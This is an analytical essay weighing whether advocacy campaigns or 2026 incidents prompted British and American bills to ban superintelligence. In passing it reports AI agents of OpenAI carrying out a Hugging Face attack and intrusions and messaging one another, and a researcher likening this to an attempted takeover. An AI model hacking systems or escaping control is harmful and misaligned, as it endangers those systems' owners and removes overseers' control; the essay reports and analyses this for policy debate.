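| When | Campaigns and legislation | Incidents, insiders and new models |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | MIRI's book; the Statement on Superintelligence; ControlAI passes 100 British supporters | |
| January to June 2026 | Two Lords debates; the kill-switch amendment; ControlAI's Canadian campaign goes public | Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from general release; Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
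| July | | Hugging Face attack; employees' letter; Anthropic discloses intrusions |
| August | Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues question OpenAI and Anthropic | METR's investigation |
| 1 to 11 September | Sanders-Casar bill announced; Sobel's bill; British letter for a ban | GPT-6 Astra; Coxon's resignation |
| 12 to 30 September | Sanders-Casar bill introduced | Amodei's essay |
| November | March in London; Sanders and Yassamin Ansari repeat their call for a ban | Claimed Riemann proof; Wang's warning; Amodei's second essay |

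The July attack came too late to explain anything in the first two rows. Seven months before the attack, Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that ControlAI had gained its hundredth supporter. But both bills to ban superintelligence appeared within about seven weeks of when OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

AI was becoming more prominent before July for several reasons besides the campaigns, so an early date does not prove that the campaigns were responsible. Da Rui and Fournes's list of recent events leaves out the attack but includes a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over the military use of AI; Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which was devoted to AI; and Anthropic's statement that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. By June, Amodei was already complaining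 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved far too slowly for AI.

ControlAI's British recruitment had even slowed. It took about a year to find the first 100 supporters, roughly eight a month, and then added 25 in the next five months. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125". Six weeks later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking for an outright ban. The incidents are the most likely reason for this burst of support, although ControlAI may also have spent the summer collecting names for the letter instead of the statement.

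### Who wrote the texts

Authorship is the best evidence of what a campaign caused. According to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, so that text would not exist without ControlAI. Authorship is weaker evidence of why Sobel thought September was a good time to introduce the bill, or why other MPs listened. The sponsors in Washington credited no outside group, but ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so it may have helped without being credited.

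Definitions can also show where a text came from. In December 2025 Miotti defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The kill-switch amendment in March and ControlAI's Canadian statement in June used almost the same three tests. Two groups are unlikely to have arrived at that combination independently.

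The Sanders-Casar bill uses a different definition, which compares AI with human cognitive performance across most domains. This is close to the wording in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the sponsors could have found it almost anywhere. The difference weakens the case that ControlAI wrote the bill but does not rule out influence, because congressional lawyers often rewrite what advocates send them.

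The language of the slowdown debate came from inside the laboratories. Employees used the word "pacing" in July, Amodei used it in September, and Altman repeated it when he agreed with Amodei. Halt advocates had instead spent years saying "pause", "ban" and "prohibit".

### What the sponsors say moved them

Sanders and Casar say they were responding to events. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in announcing the bill that the legislation "addresses these recent events", and quoted messages that the OpenAI agents had sent one another. It also accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful to honour their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Common Dreams adds that Casar had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions in August and received no answer to most of his questions. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) likewise connects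 the American and British bills to the fear of systems escaping control.

Politicians have a reason to credit events, since a frightening event justifies a bill better than a meeting with a lobbyist does. Campaigners have the opposite incentive and tend to take credit for whatever follows a briefing. There is evidence that both a campaign and an event influenced Casar. MIRI's book had convinced him before the attack, which suggests that the attack explains the timing of his bill and the book helps explain why he wanted a ban. Sanders had already demanded a pause, and Axios called that part of his September announcement "renewed", so the ban was the new element.

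Other politicians responded to the same summer's events without proposing a ban. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. The Associated Press reported that possible presidential candidates were also rushing to release proposals. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight. These proposals are probably the best guide to what American politicians would have offered if nobody had campaigned for a halt.

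The announcement of the American ban also relied on work by people who do not campaign for a ban. Investigators had uncovered the agents' messages, and METR's findings were central to Amodei's essay. ControlAI objects to groups that test models and leave action to others, but in this case others did act, and the testing gave them much stronger evidence.

### Countries with and without a campaign

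ControlAI has campaigned in Britain, Canada and the United States, where legislators have proposed or endorsed a prohibition. Its campaign in Germany has barely begun.

ControlAI did not campaign in Finland, Norway or France, but the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched the September statement on controlling frontier AI, and France called the Security Council meeting on the subject. Neither initiative included a ban. Incidents and experts' warnings therefore seem to have been enough to make heads of government talk about losing control of AI, while proposals for a ban appeared mainly where ControlAI had briefed legislators.

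The comparison covers very few countries, and ControlAI did not choose them at random. Much of the argument about superintelligence takes place in English, so legislators in London and Washington might have sponsored a ban even without ControlAI's campaigns. The American campaign was also small. Its staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees, had met 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices by spring 2026, according to lgonza.

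Governments do not show this difference. The leaders of Canada and Germany signed the same statement as Finland's leader, and the British prime minister asked for guardrails. ControlAI expects ministers to follow legislators, and may say that they have not had time to do so. So far, there is no sign that its briefings have made any government more willing to accept a ban.

### Whether prepared groups can use a shock

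Drawing on Mark and Paul Engler, PauseAI argues that only a movement built in advance can make use of a sudden surge of protest. Da Rui and Fournes published this argument in the summer, so the following months were a fair first test of it.

The surge did not come. PauseAI UK's November march followed the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, but going by the report in Yeni Şafak, it was not clearly larger than February's. PauseAI can reasonably say it lacked the money to be ready. The shock may also have been too small, since nobody died and most people had never heard of Hugging Face. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find coverage of the attack.

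PauseAI also uses only part of the Englers' argument. *This Is an Uprising* (2016) describes movements that create their own moments through disruptive protest and personal sacrifice, and then train newcomers. PauseAI allows only lawful protest. That choice is defensible, but it makes the movement more dependent on shocks that other people cause.

ControlAI is better evidence that preparation mattered. Before July it had a definition, a list of sympathetic parliamentarians and experience of drafting an amendment with Sobel. His bill was ready seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. ControlAI was also quick to use bad news. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, linked this to what OpenAI had acknowledged days earlier, that it could not rule out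 "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. In September Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, told governments not to wait for another warning shot.

Even with preparation, ControlAI did not fully control the message. When Ahmed asked Berger in July what success would look like, she named investment in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails, but did not mention a ban.

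The American law on oil spills shows what preparation can achieve in better conditions. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The following year it passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final version. Legislators already knew the bills and the arguments, so they only had to settle their differences. But they were regulating a trade that would continue, and the president was willing to sign. A ban on superintelligence would end the central project of several very rich companies, against the president's wishes. ControlAI's preparation has led to a bill after a shock, but the bill is still far from becoming policy.

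### Whether the debate would have happened anyway

A sceptic could argue that the incidents and the laboratory leaders would have produced the same debate even if halt advocates had said nothing since January 2025. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, explains the reception of Amodei's essay in roughly this way. He says Coxon had made the fear mainstream, the hacks had made it credible, and American companies were far enough ahead of China to accept some delay. None of these was the work of a campaign, unless Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated effort. Alberto offers no evidence that it was and considers the question irrelevant, but the answer would matter a great deal for judging what the campaigns caused.

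Polling also supports the sceptic, because AI rose sharply in importance for American voters just after Coxon resigned. So does the case of Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, whom ControlAI had criticised for leaving extinction out of a paper. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in which he said that if people built AI as fast as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He attributes his alarm to recent evidence, including the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

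The sceptic is probably right about the debate over slowing down but has a weaker case on the ban. The table's judgements are rough, and better evidence about private meetings could change them.

| Result | Without the campaigns since January 2025 | Without the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | Would not exist | Possible, since the kill-switch amendment came first |
| British letter for a ban | Very unlikely | Possible, with fewer names |
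| Sanders-Casar bill | A pause likely, a ban doubtful | Later and probably weaker |
| World leaders' September statement | Much the same | Unlikely in that form |
| Amodei's essay | Much the same | Milder |

Starting the comparison in January 2025 also leaves out MIRI's older influence. Many people in the laboratories first came across the idea that AI might kill everyone in Yudkowsky's writing, which helps explain why they recognised the July attack as a warning. But his influence is also awkward for MIRI, because Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building artificial general intelligence.

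### Whether talk of slowing down helps a ban

Advocates of a halt can cite the industry's fears without accepting the remedy it proposes. After Wang's warning in November, Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress regulated the industry, and again called for a pause and a ban. The last stage of Amodei's plan with China is a full pause, so anyone who takes the plan seriously has to consider one.

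His plan may also be harder to enforce than a halt. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. Nobody can measure how fast an AI is improving itself, and from outside, a data centre training that AI's successor looks like one answering users' questions. Governments that tried to limit that speed might therefore end up limiting chips and training runs, as an agreement already drafted by MIRI would do.

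But the debate could also take the place of a ban. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to industry self-regulation and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made a similar complaint about Wang, who had not said that Meta would stop or that a government should make it stop. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

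The conflict is about whether superintelligence can be built safely, as well as who is in charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build and govern it. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe competent, moderately cautious companies can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify what Anthropic does. A legislator who agrees with Amodei has no reason to prohibit superintelligence and would want inspectors and good procedures, which is close to what the White House accord offers.

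China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but taking away its chips does not make it stop. If Chinese officials come to see every call for restraint as a trick to keep them behind, it will be harder to persuade them to accept MIRI's treaty than it was before the essay.

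The danger of displacement is smaller in American law than it looks. Amodei presents his principles for legislation as a minimum and, according to thezvi, opposes broad preemption of state laws. If Congress passed a law on those terms, California could still ban the training of superintelligence.
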